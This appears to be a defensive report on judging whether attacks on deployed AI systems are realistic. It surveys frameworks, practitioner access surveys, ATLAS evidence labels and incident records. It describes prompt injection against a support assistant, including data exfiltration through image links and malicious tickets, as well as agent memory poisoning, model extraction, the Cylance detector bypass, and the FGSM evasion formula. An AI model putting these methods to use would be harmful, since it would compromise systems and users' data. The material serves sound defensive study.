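Removing the assistant's email tool gives only limited protection against prompt injection. Direct prompt injection can still leak data, because the attacker is the person reading the chat. Indirect prompt injection can still mislead customers, for example by giving them a fraudster's phone number. It may also still leak data. OWASP describes how a manipulated model can output a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the address. If the chat window loads images automatically, it sends the data to that server.

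The shop might be able to keep email if the assistant can write only to the address on the current customer's account. The email program would have to enforce this limit, because a prompt injection could override an instruction in the prompt. The shop would also have to stop the assistant from changing that address.

Now that the marketplace has moved its photo check from the phone to a server, sellers can no longer take the model file, alter it or calculate with it. But they now have a reason to copy the model through queries, because a copy would let them practise in private again. Copying is practical only if one account can check thousands of photos, so a limit on uploads could make it theoretical again. Overloading becomes realistic because all sellers now share one server. The company also becomes responsible for rejected photos, which used to stay on the seller's phone but now reach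 its server. A compromise is to keep the check on the phone for quick feedback and repeat it on the server before the photo goes online.

### How published schemes would sort the same systems

Several organisations publish schemes that divide AI security by type of system or by part of a system. These schemes mostly help a team choose defences, and they rule out fewer attacks than the four tests do.

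NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls (safeguards such as access limits and monitoring), to AI. Each adaptation, or overlay, selects and adjusts controls for one kind of use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

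The bank's classifier counts as predictive AI, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives classification and credit underwriting as examples. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of its predictive AI overlay with two worked examples: predicting when machines need maintenance, and screening job applicants. In both, the organisation updates the model from the results, so poisoning is a concern. The outline also includes a control to stop training data and model details from leaking. When filtering attacks, the bank set aside poisoning as inapplicable and the privacy attacks as theoretical, so the overlay would add work unless the bank tailored the controls, as NIST expects organisations to do.

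The shop's assistant falls between two NIST overlays, one for generative AI and one for single agents. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, describe the generative overlay as covering internal users, with retrieval and either a local or a hosted model. The shop's assistant serves customers and acts on its own, which makes it closer to a single agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* gives an office assistant that creates calendar entries as an example of a single agent. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, and the shop would need both.

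The photo classifier is predictive AI, but the January outline distinguishes only between models on the organisation's premises and models that a third party hosts. A model on a stranger's phone fits neither category, and all but one of the verdicts on whether an attack on the classifier is realistic depend on that fact.

None of these overlays is ready to use. NIST planned to release public drafts of the general volume and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026. Its project page of 20 October still has only the January outline, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

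MITRE's own scheme, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), is for people who assess the security of US government systems. It divides a system into four elements and matches threats to controls for each: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (software), the AI model and the AI data. All three example systems have all four elements, so this division removes nothing from the list, but it helps a team assign each threat to someone. For the assistant, for example, the model and its training data belong to the provider.

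SAFE-AI defines AI data as data for training and tuning. The shop's document store doesn't fit that definition, so a team would have to put it under the environment with other storage. The team could then easily overlook that a support ticket can contain instructions to the model.

Kressel and colleagues also offer a rule about leaks. If a locally run model doesn't change when it processes sensitive information, that information can't later leak from the model itself. Otherwise, the organisation should treat the whole model as sensitive. By this rule, the bank's model was sensitive from the start, and every round of customer feedback would add to what it might reveal.

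The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, designed its MAESTRO method for agents. The method has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team looks for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross layers. MAESTRO suits the assistant well because a malicious ticket enters through data operations, influences the foundation model, and causes harm through the agent framework. It is a poor fit for the two classifiers, which have no agent framework and don't interact with other agents.

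Even schemes for agents have gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of cooperating agents. The best, from OWASP's agent security project, covered 65.3%. A language model suggested the threats and a specialist reviewed them, so the percentage is only a rough guide. The score also matters less to the shop, which has a single agent.

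### Whether a tool can do the filtering

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that automates much of this work. ThreatForest uses language models to read an application's source code and list threats. For each threat, it builds an attack tree, which breaks the attacker's goal into smaller steps. It then matches each step to a technique and suggests a defence. In the paper's evaluation, the techniques came from ATT&CK rather than ATLAS.

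Parts of the tool resemble the test of whether the target exists. The tool rejects threats that name a component it didn't find in the code, and it lowers the estimated probability of any step that involves technology the application lacks. It can also ask the team about facts that aren't in the code.

The evaluation used seven sample applications. For each application, ThreatForest produced on average 12 threats, about 240 attack steps and 89 different techniques. A panel of AI raters scored the threats, trees and defences between 0.63 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. But the panel accepted only 29% of the matches between steps and techniques. It accepted 44% for a chatbot, the sample most like the shop's assistant.

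The tool matches each attack step to the technique whose description has the closest embedding. The minimum similarity was so low that 1,584 of 1,585 steps got a technique, whether or not a good match existed. For example, the tool matched "insider holds permissions to a database" to a technique about running code on a cloud service.

Leo and colleagues also had the same language model do the whole job in one session, naming techniques from memory. This cut the cost from $7.78 to $1.33 per application, and the panel accepted 63% of the matches, but this version found only 87 steps and about 29 techniques. The raters came from the same model family as the system they were judging, so they might have rated these matches too favorably. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and a current one would probably do better.

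ThreatForest is more useful for suggesting threats than for eliminating them. In five of the seven applications, it found at least one technique for each of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, which is thorough but leaves the team with a long list to cut. The shop could use it to look for threats its staff had missed, then apply the four tests to the results. The marketplace has less reason to trust it, because all seven samples were cloud applications. Leo and colleagues didn't separately measure how often the tool suggests threats that don't apply, which a team would need to know before using it to filter.

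## How much access do outsiders have to deployed models?

Engineers can usually tell whether an outsider could reach a given part of their own system, but it is harder to know how common such access is across companies. The most detailed evidence is a 2023 survey of AI practitioners. About a third of them let third parties send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Very few exposed the training data or the model itself.

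### What practitioners allowed

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited participants between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through social media, online AI communities and personal contacts, and asked each to answer for one project. About half had models in production. They excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, because they wanted people directly involved with models or data. The results are therefore more relevant to systems like the bank's fraud classifier than to an assistant built on a hosted model.

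The main questions asked whether third parties could reach the training data and the model's parameters, and how many queries they could make and outputs they could see. The most common answers were:

- 32.8% let third parties send inputs and see outputs, but nothing else.
- 25.1% gave no access at all.
- 7.4% let third parties send inputs without seeing the outputs, as when a company scores job applications and keeps the scores to itself.

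Only 1.8% of participants gave outsiders access to everything. These percentages are of all participants, including the 25.1% who skipped at least one of the questions. Among the 203 who answered every question, about 44% allowed access to inputs and outputs, and a third allowed no access.

Grosse and colleagues then worked out how many of the systems met the conditions for each attack. The table includes property inference, which uses a model's parameters to learn a general fact about its training data, such as the share of women in it.

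| Attack | What a third party needs | Participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | Access to the training data, and sending inputs later | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Access to the parameters, and sending inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Sending inputs, without access to the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Sending inputs and seeing outputs | 35.3% |
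| Membership inference | Sending inputs and seeing outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Access to the parameters | 4.8% |

Attacks that need only queries were possible on about a third of the systems, while attacks that need the training data or the parameters were possible on fewer than 7%. The small percentages represent very few participants, since 4.1% of the sample is only 11 people. Even when an attack is possible, attackers may not use it. Black-box evasion is still seldom seen, partly because attackers often have simpler ways to fool a model.

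Access did not correlate with participants' security knowledge or company size. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may matter more. If so, a team can't assume that a company with good security staff restricts access to its model, because the product may require giving outsiders access.

### What researchers assumed

Grosse and colleagues also compared these survey answers with the assumptions in published attacks. For queries, they used earlier reviews of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model extraction.

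| Queries | Participants who set this limit | Evasion papers that needed this many | Extraction papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% of participants didn't answer. The attacks in most extraction papers (25 of 40) needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of participants set a limit in that range. Practitioners tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

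This mismatch is easy to overstate, because an attack that needs 5,000 queries also works on a model with no query limit. The rows add up to about 29% of participants allowing at least 100 queries and about 17% allowing more than 100,000. An attack that needs fewer than 100 could reach up to 44% of participants, which is why Grosse and colleagues want researchers to design attacks that need fewer queries.

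They also warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because limits are easy to change. If a team marks extraction as theoretical because customers get 50 queries each, it should record that limit next to the verdict, since somebody in sales may raise it.

The gap looks wider for poisoning. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered 10 to 30%. To do the same to a bank with a million training records, an outsider would have to tamper with at least 100,000 of them. Since few participants gave direct access to their training data, Grosse and colleagues looked at how much of it came from public sources, where an attacker might plant something. About 30% of participants used no public data, and 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public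 sources. They estimated that fewer than 11% fell in the 10 to 30% range that most papers studied.

This last figure is weak. The questionnaire, as printed in the paper, has no answer for shares between 15% and 25%, which is half of the range in question. Participants with those shares had to choose a different answer or skip the question, so the range probably looks rarer than it is. But the comparison overstates how much data an attacker could alter, because no one attacker controls all the public data that a company collects. Some later poisoning attacks also need only a tiny share of the data, which makes the percentage a poorer guide.

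Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they examined (counting both forms of evasion as one) were possible on some of the participants' systems. But they also found that researchers tended to assume attackers can do more than they realistically can.

Extraction research still assumes that attackers can make many queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, many of them between 10,000 and 50,000. Attacks that used only artificial images usually needed millions, so an attacker without suitable images usually needs far more access. Few of the papers explicitly stated their assumptions about the attacker. The review includes many older papers, so it doesn't show whether the assumptions are improving.

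### How far to trust the survey

The survey recorded practitioners' beliefs about access, which could be wrong. The questionnaire accepted educated guesses for the questions about queries and data sources. Its question about the number of queries covered the model's whole time in service, so anyone thinking of a daily limit would have given a number that was far too low. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of models that took no outside queries, 48.1% and 36.5%.

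The survey's figures for access may be too low, because respondents could misjudge who counts as an outsider or what an outsider can reach. Grosse and colleagues counted a company's clients as people within the company and used "third party" to mean anyone at all. The bank might have answered that its fraud classifier was closed to third parties because only cardholders can submit a payment, but a thief with stolen cards can submit payments too. A developer who hides a model inside a phone app might likewise report that nobody can see the parameters, although researchers have extracted many such models.

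Internet scans provide a partial check, because they find reachable systems whether or not the owners know they are exposed. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research team SentinelLABS with the scanning firm Censys, covers Ollama, a program for running open-weight language models. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Scans over 293 days found 175,108 publicly reachable hosts. Nearly half advertised tool calling, though this doesn't show that their owners had connected any useful tools. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 public services across 15 such programs, with critical operations widely accessible without a login.

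These numbers are large, but they don't show what share of deployments is exposed, because a scan can't count the systems it can't reach. Many of the Ollama hosts were on home or telecom networks, and 36% appeared only once. The scans are still a good reason for a team to check its own machines from outside before it marks an attack inapplicable on the grounds that outsiders can't reach the model.

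Among the participants who said third parties couldn't access their training data, at least 42% still took some of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half. The 6.6% figure for poisoning covers only direct access, so it understates the risk. More experienced practitioners tended to use less public data, but the correlation was weak.

Attackers can also reach a system through a reused model. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who puts a backdoor in a popular model doesn't need access to the training data of any company that later adapts it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces such problems from models with vulnerability reports in a database from the security company Protect AI to related models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and to code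 on GitHub that used them. A team can do a smaller version of this by checking where its base model came from and whether anyone has reported a problem with it.

Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which accounts only for chance, not for the bias from recruiting through contacts and online communities, mostly in Europe and North America. The answers are also more than three years old.

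*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and 15 students about their concerns and education. The survey didn't cover who could reach a model, so it doesn't update the earlier findings on access. Five of the 12 professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Concern about attacks correlated with training in security but not with training in machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues call their evidence on industry practice exploratory, which seems right for a sample of this size.

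They asked the eight professionals who had worked with neural networks which attack on these networks was most likely to apply. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model. In the 2023 survey, however, only 6.6% of participants had open training data, while 39.5% let third parties send inputs. Eight people are too few to establish a pattern, but a team might well worry most about an attack that outsiders are least able to carry out.

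In the harder of the two security puzzles the students tried, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot. They played an insider who had built the whole system and had access to the training data. It may be a good exercise, but an outsider would rarely start with that access.

### Why agents reverse the mismatch

Research on agents assumes much less access. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers, including 86 on threats to agents. Of the 77 threat papers that stated what access the attacker had to the model:

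- 51.9% assumed black-box access
- 27.3% needed no access to the model at all
- 15.6% assumed white-box access
- 5.2% assumed gray-box access, such as knowing the operator's standing instructions

In about four out of five papers, the attacker needed no inside knowledge of the model. Attackers needed access to training or to the calculations inside the model in about 21% of the threat papers, the ability to run tools in 5.8%, and permission to write to the agent's memory in 2.3%. Most attacks on memory didn't need that permission, since attackers could, for example, use ordinary conversation to get the agent to store something harmful.

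An attacker with no access to the model still needs some access to the system, because they have to put text somewhere the agent will read it. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attacker who does this without messaging the agent, by publishing a description of a malicious tool that the agent selects when it searches for a suitable one.

This is the main reason agents reverse the earlier mismatch. A bank can hide its classifier's parameters and training data without making the product worse for customers, but a shop's support assistant has to read support tickets, which anyone can file. Indirect prompt injection also takes less work than evasion, since one sentence in plain English may be enough, while evasion could take hundreds of queries. If the shop uses a hosted model, the attacker can often rent the same one and practise in private.

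*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) suggests that this last condition is common. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed-source models, and 14 used models without fine-tuning, so those 14 had no training data of their own for an outsider to poison.

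But the same survey shows that the reversal is incomplete. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and external customers were the main users of 40%. An outsider can't type into an agent that only employees use. Yet in 56.8% of the threat papers with an identifiable entry point, the attack came through the user's message or the operator's standing instructions. So for about half of the deployed agents, much of the research still overstates an outsider's access.

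Outsiders may still be able to reach those agents, because an employee's agent can read a supplier's invoice or a customer's email. Shahriar and colleagues found 24 papers that attacked agents through tool responses, 20 through what the agent observes (such as a web page), and 17 through retrieved documents.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data, so an attack on one could be serious. But the teams they interviewed often limited what an agent could do, for example by giving it read-only access or having a person approve important steps. The teams did this mainly to make agents reliable, and security was partly a by-product. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

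The counts of papers need even more caution, because they measure what researchers chose to study, not what attackers do. Half of the papers assume black-box access, but that doesn't mean half of real attacks are black-box. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that convenience explains part of the pattern, since a black-box experiment requires no model weights or training, and testing a chat message is easier than building a system of several agents. They still take the many black-box successes as evidence that attackers can compromise agents without special privileges. The papers support that conclusion, at least in the laboratory, but they can't show how often such compromises happen in practice. A low count also doesn't make a technique safe to discard. None of the papers covers an attack on the step in which an agent reviews its own work, possibly because nobody has tried one.

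## What evidence shows that a technique has been used?

Evidence that attackers have used a technique comes mainly from ATLAS, which labels each technique by the evidence behind it, and from wider collections of AI incidents. These sources can often show that an attacker has used a technique at least once, but they are much worse at showing how frequently attackers use it, because victims may hide an attack or never notice it, while researchers and security companies publicise their demonstrations. Outsiders can reach many deployed AI systems, but that access doesn't show that anyone attacks them.

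### The three maturity labels

MITRE defines three levels for the maturity label in the ATLAS data. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter based on this label as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

| Label | Evidence behind it | Example | Entries, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research | Extract AI Model: copying a private model by querying it | 10 |
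| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system | Create Proxy AI Model: getting a stand-in for the target's model to practise on | 22 |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | Evade AI Model: making a model misjudge an input | 20 |

The examples and counts come from the data file behind the matrix in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (version 5.1.0, late 2025). The 52 entries are the first in the file, and MITRE created them all between 2021 and 2023, before it added most of the techniques on agents. The proportions in the rest of the catalogue may therefore be quite different.

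Only three of the 20 realized entries are mainly about fooling or altering a model: evasion, poisoning the training data, and tampering with the model directly. At least six are ordinary steps in a break-in that ATT&CK also lists, such as setting up accounts or logging in with someone else's password, and another is acquiring consumer hardware.

The label also depends on how MITRE divides up the techniques. ATLAS has two entries with nearly the same wording for sending a model many queries and training a copy on the answers. Train Proxy via Replication, labelled "demonstrated", applies when the attacker wants a copy to practise on, while Extract AI Model, labelled only "feasible", applies when the attacker wants the model itself, for example to avoid paying for each query. The victim's query logs would look much the same in both cases.

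A company that trains on a public dataset could likewise conclude that poisoning is realized or only demonstrated, depending on which entry it reads first. PromptRiskDB, a site built from MITRE's data, lists Poison Training Data as realized but *Publish Poisoned Datasets* as only demonstrated. A third entry, on supply-chain attacks through data, also covers public datasets and is listed as realized, but it includes ordinary malware hidden in the data.

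### What a label means for one system

The label describes a technique, not a particular system, so a team may find that a realized technique doesn't apply to its system and that its main exposure is to one that is only feasible. For example, poisoning is realized, but the bank with the fraud classifier can set it aside because outsiders can't add anything to its fixed set of past transactions. Membership inference is only feasible, but a hospital whose model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease should take it very seriously. If the hospital filtered the matrix for realized techniques, it would miss membership inference.

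The label is relevant to only the last two of the four tests. If a technique is labeled realized, some attacker had the knowledge and control it needs, and presumably a motive. This is weak evidence if the incident involved a different kind of system. For example, Evade AI Model covers both malware that gets past a detector and deepfakes that fool a face check. MITRE (2023) cites an attack on a face-recognition system at a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of over $77 million. This incident would be enough to label evasion as realized, but the bank can learn very little from it about whether card thieves probe fraud classifiers.

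MITRE's definition requires only one incident, so the label doesn't distinguish a technique that criminals used once, years ago, from one they use every day. The definition also gives no reason to lower the label after vendors fix a weakness.

Evidence that a technique has been used can emerge quickly. MITRE added the poisoning of agents' memory to ATLAS in September 2025, and Microsoft reported finding it in real use in February 2026. If a team had dismissed the technique in September for lack of incidents, its assessment would have been out of date within five months.

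### Incidents and exercises

ATLAS draws a similar line between its case studies, each of which is either an incident or an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* shows three of them:

- an incident from December 2022, in which an unknown attacker targeted PyTorch, a software toolkit for building models
- an incident from July 2025, in which an unknown attacker targeted OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants
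- an exercise from August 2019, in which researchers at Brown University targeted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model

In the first incident, some PyTorch users installed a malicious package, and in the second, malware used OpenAI's service to receive commands, so neither involved fooling a model.

MITRE breaks the exercise down into five steps, the PyTorch incident into three and the OpenAI incident into one. Three cases can't establish that exercises are generally recorded in more detail than incidents, but this is to be expected because researchers know everything they did, while the victim of an unknown attacker has to work it out from whatever traces are left.

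The 57 case studies in the May 2026 release include exercises as well as real attacks, so the total isn't a count of attacks, although EC-Council calls them all "real-world". CTID (2024), a research centre within MITRE, more carefully describes a batch of new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic exercises. Of the four examples in the CyberDefenders guide, only Tay is a specific attack by outsiders. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. In 2016, users fed it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Two of the other examples are the work of researchers or red teams, and the remaining one is a general description of prompt injection.

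An exercise on a similar system can be more useful evidence than a real attack on a different one. If a red team made a support assistant leak other customers' tickets, the online shop would learn more from that than from a real break-in at a camera maker. But an exercise shows only that the attack works, not that real attackers have a motive to use it, because the red team was paid to try.

ATT&CK also records particular attacker groups and their campaigns. For example, MITRE added campaigns against US water utilities in the October 2026 release, so a water company can study attacks on its own industry. An ATLAS case study with an unknown attacker, like the two incidents above, gives a team less information.

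### An audit of eight well-known cases

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) checked whether well-known attacks on machine learning described as "real-world" met two conditions for that label. The attack had to hit a business, government or other organisation that didn't want it to happen, and the attacker had to act with malice. They found that published cases often failed these conditions.

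They started with the case studies in ATLAS. They dropped any that had no other detailed source, and any in which people did all the work by hand, such as Tay. They then added some prominent papers that presented their attacks as practical. This left eight cases:

- a bypass of Cylance's malware detector
- an attack on a spam filter
- a theft from a government tax system
- a copy of a translation model
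- a case of copied search results
- an attack on speaker verification
- a leak of a face-recognition company's data
- a hat with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from face recognition

Excluding manual attacks makes sense for a study of machine-learning methods, but those are the attacks that ordinary troublemakers are most likely to carry out. Requiring a second source may have excluded other attacks too. Raff and colleagues looked for black-box poisoning and found none, although attackers had poisoned VirusTotal's file classifier by submitting altered samples. The eight cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people attack AI systems by whatever method.

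For each case, Raff and colleagues noted which of six issues limited the risk:

1. The attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods outside machine learning.
4. The attack took place only in an academic setting, with curated data, and ignored the rest of the system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or even a live system, but without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
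6. An outside party found the weakness and told the victim, who took action. An attacker would have had the means and a reason, but nobody may have confirmed a real attack.

Some of these issues count more than others against an attack. A team has good grounds to call a technique theoretical if there is an easier route or the attack misses its goal. Raff and colleagues make both points about the hat, since any guard who sees an obvious sticker on someone's forehead will know that the person is hiding something. An available defence is a weaker reason, because the attack still works on every company that hasn't adopted the defence. Disclosure by an outside party is hardly a reason for doubt, as the Cylance case shows.

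Cylance sold an anti-virus product that used a machine-learning model to detect malware. To avoid false alarms, the product also had a list of features that marked a file as trustworthy. Researchers found the list by reverse-engineering the product, then inserted strings from it into malicious files. The product classified those files as harmless.

The only issue Raff and colleagues noted was that the researchers had reported the weakness to the company. They thought a more robust model was one of the few workable fixes, and Cylance's response reportedly included one. The attack was possible because anti-virus companies sell to home users, so anyone could get a copy of the software and study it. The marketplace's photo classifier has the same problem, since every seller has the file. Researchers had already described a version of the method for spam filters in 2005, in which the spammer adds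 words that usually appear in legitimate email.

The Cylance bypass was realistic by the four tests. The detector existed, anyone could buy it, studying it took skill but no special access, and malware authors gain from getting past anti-virus software. A confirmed criminal case would have made the evidence stronger, but a company selling such a product shouldn't have waited for one.

In the translation case, by contrast, Raff and colleagues concluded that the company needed no defence. Researchers had sent sentences to a commercial translation service, collected the translations, and used them to train a model that performed as well as the original. Raff and colleagues noted that the setting was academic, that there was no malice, and that a real thief wouldn't get what they wanted. The researchers had copied only one pair of languages, while such services support more than 100 languages.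 Copying every pair would take over 5,000 runs of the attack and a supply of real sentences in each language. A thief might as well build a translation service from scratch, without the legal risk.

This argument works if the thief wants to compete with the whole product. Somebody who only needs English to German, or who wants a copy to practise on before attacking the real service, has to run the attack just once. Of the two ATLAS entries for copying a model, one covers theft and the other covers making a practice copy, and MITRE had stronger evidence for the practice copy. The translation company could reasonably call theft of its whole product theoretical, but it would need to consider the practice copy separately.

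Raff and colleagues used the cases to support a broader argument, based on a model of costs, that most companies don't need specially hardened models. The audit is more than three years old, and none of its eight cases involves prompt injection or an agent. ATLAS has since gained many cases that do. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe contributed more than 20 new case studies, and MITRE has started publishing rapid-response reports after major events. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reports that in February MITRE analysed a set of incidents involving the OpenClaw agent. The six issues are still useful for checking new cases. A team reading about an attack on an agent can ask whether the attacker had an easier route, or whether anyone besides the researchers would have wanted the result.

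### What incident collections can count

Companies that defend ordinary networks share threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange examined which sources a similar service for AI could use. They rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable. None of the other collections they reviewed provides a count of attacks.

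| Collection | What it holds | Why it isn't a count of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,366 incidents, from 5,499 reports, by March 2026 | Most of its purpose is to record harm, with or without an attacker |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | It covers weaknesses, including bias, and has few contributors |
| Records of malicious model files | A few documented cases, mainly on Hugging Face | They include only files that somebody found |
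| Prompt injection datasets | Up to 602,000 samples in one dataset | The samples are for research and testing |

The AI Incident Database includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Neither harm required an attack. A researcher could separate out the attacks if every entry recorded whether someone had intended harm. The database has optional fields for such details, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. Most entries have only the basics, such as the date, the system and who was harmed. The number of reports per incident, about four on average, is even less useful for identifying attacks, because a dramatic accident will attract more reports than a quiet theft.

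AVID is much smaller. One of its two reports from 2025 describes a model that rates the sentiment of a text. The model's ratings of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" were biased depending on the country. The developer should know about this flaw, but it doesn't involve an attacker.

Readers should be suspicious of larger counts of attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a figure of 500 attacks from an analysis of what they call a MITRE ATLAS dataset, with 53.6% aimed at models, 35.2% at data and 11.2% at deployment. ATLAS had only 57 case studies two months after their paper came out, and some of those were exercises. The 500 records therefore aren't ATLAS case studies, and a team shouldn't use the percentages to decide where to spend its money.

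It also helps to check whether an "AI attack" targeted an AI system or only used AI as a tool. For example, ATT&CK's October 2026 release includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The breach is relevant to anyone who runs a network, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the attacks on models described here.

Threat intelligence is better at recognising attacks that somebody has already seen. Companies can share a malicious model file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) and block any file that matches. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes for two such models on Hugging Face. A small change to the file produces a different hash, so they suggest methods that also recognise near copies. They mention suspicious weights and unusual patterns in datasets as possible signs of tampering with a model, but researchers still need to work out how to define and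 test such signs.

Prompt injection is harder to share in this way because an attacker can express the same instruction in many ways. Evasion has a similar problem because each altered input may be unique. So the public record will probably always be better for malicious files than for attacks that arrive as ordinary input.

### Hidden attacks and publicised demonstrations

Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or to avoid showing others how the attack worked. MITRE has tried to make reporting easier, and its website for sharing AI incidents opened in September 2024, according to CTID.

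Victims can't report an attack to a website if they never notice it. When a thief gets a stolen card past the bank's classifier, the bank eventually learns of the fraud from the cardholder. But it may not learn whether the thief tested the classifier with small payments or was just lucky, so it will record the case as card fraud. The marketplace may never find out that a seller altered the photo check on their own phone. Someone copying a model through queries can look like a good customer who uses it heavily.

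Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because the people who carry them out want publicity. Academics need publications, and security companies want to show that they understand new threats. Trend Micro, for example, announced that ATLAS had accepted its case study on attacks through cloud containers in a post that also promoted its own security platform. That doesn't make the case study wrong, but techniques that make a good talk or advertisement are more likely to be recorded. Dull methods, such as guessing a password, are probably under-represented.

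Unreported attacks leave too few techniques labelled as realized, and publicity adds to the number labelled as demonstrated, so the two biases don't cancel out. We would see a catalogue with many demonstrations and few incidents whether attackers had little interest in AI systems or were attacking them all the time without anyone noticing.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an attack hasn't been used if victims would be likely to notice and report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each victim of a quiet attack has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. After 100 such attacks, there is a 13% chance that nobody has reported one (0.98^100). If victims of a more obvious attack report it 20% of the time, the chance of no reports is 11% after only ten attacks. So a lack of reports is much better evidence against an attack that empties a bank account than against one that copies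 a model or identifies someone in its training data.

Other lists provide a partial check. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. PromptRiskDB shows three AI-related flaws that appear in ATLAS case studies but not on CISA's list. Each case study may describe a demonstration, or CISA may lack evidence of the attack, so a team would have to read each one to find out.

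A company can sometimes find better evidence in its own records than in any public collection. The bank can ask its fraud investigators how often a run of small payments came before a large theft. The shop can search its old support tickets for text addressed to the assistant instead of the staff. Even a few examples would be stronger evidence about that system than a realized label, because they would show that somebody had already tried the attack there.

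## Why do attackers seldom use optimised inputs against classifiers?

An attacker can try to get past a classifier by calculating an input that fools it or by guessing until something works. Researchers have mostly studied calculation, but the attackers we know about mostly guess. Guessing takes less effort, doesn't require a copy of the model, and often works. Calculation is most likely to be worthwhile when attackers can obtain the model and gain something from each success.

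### How a gradient-based attack works

Most optimised attacks rely on gradients. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. An attacker instead changes the input to increase the loss. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the loss, and how quickly.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The formula, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) give it in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, is:

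x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the loss. The sign function discards the size of each component of the gradient, so the attacker moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, ε. In a photograph, ε might be a change in brightness too small to notice. But the model combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so small changes to all of them, each in the direction that increases the loss, can add up to a different label.

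Stronger methods take many smaller steps. The basic iterative method recalculates the gradient after each step and keeps the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point near the original input.

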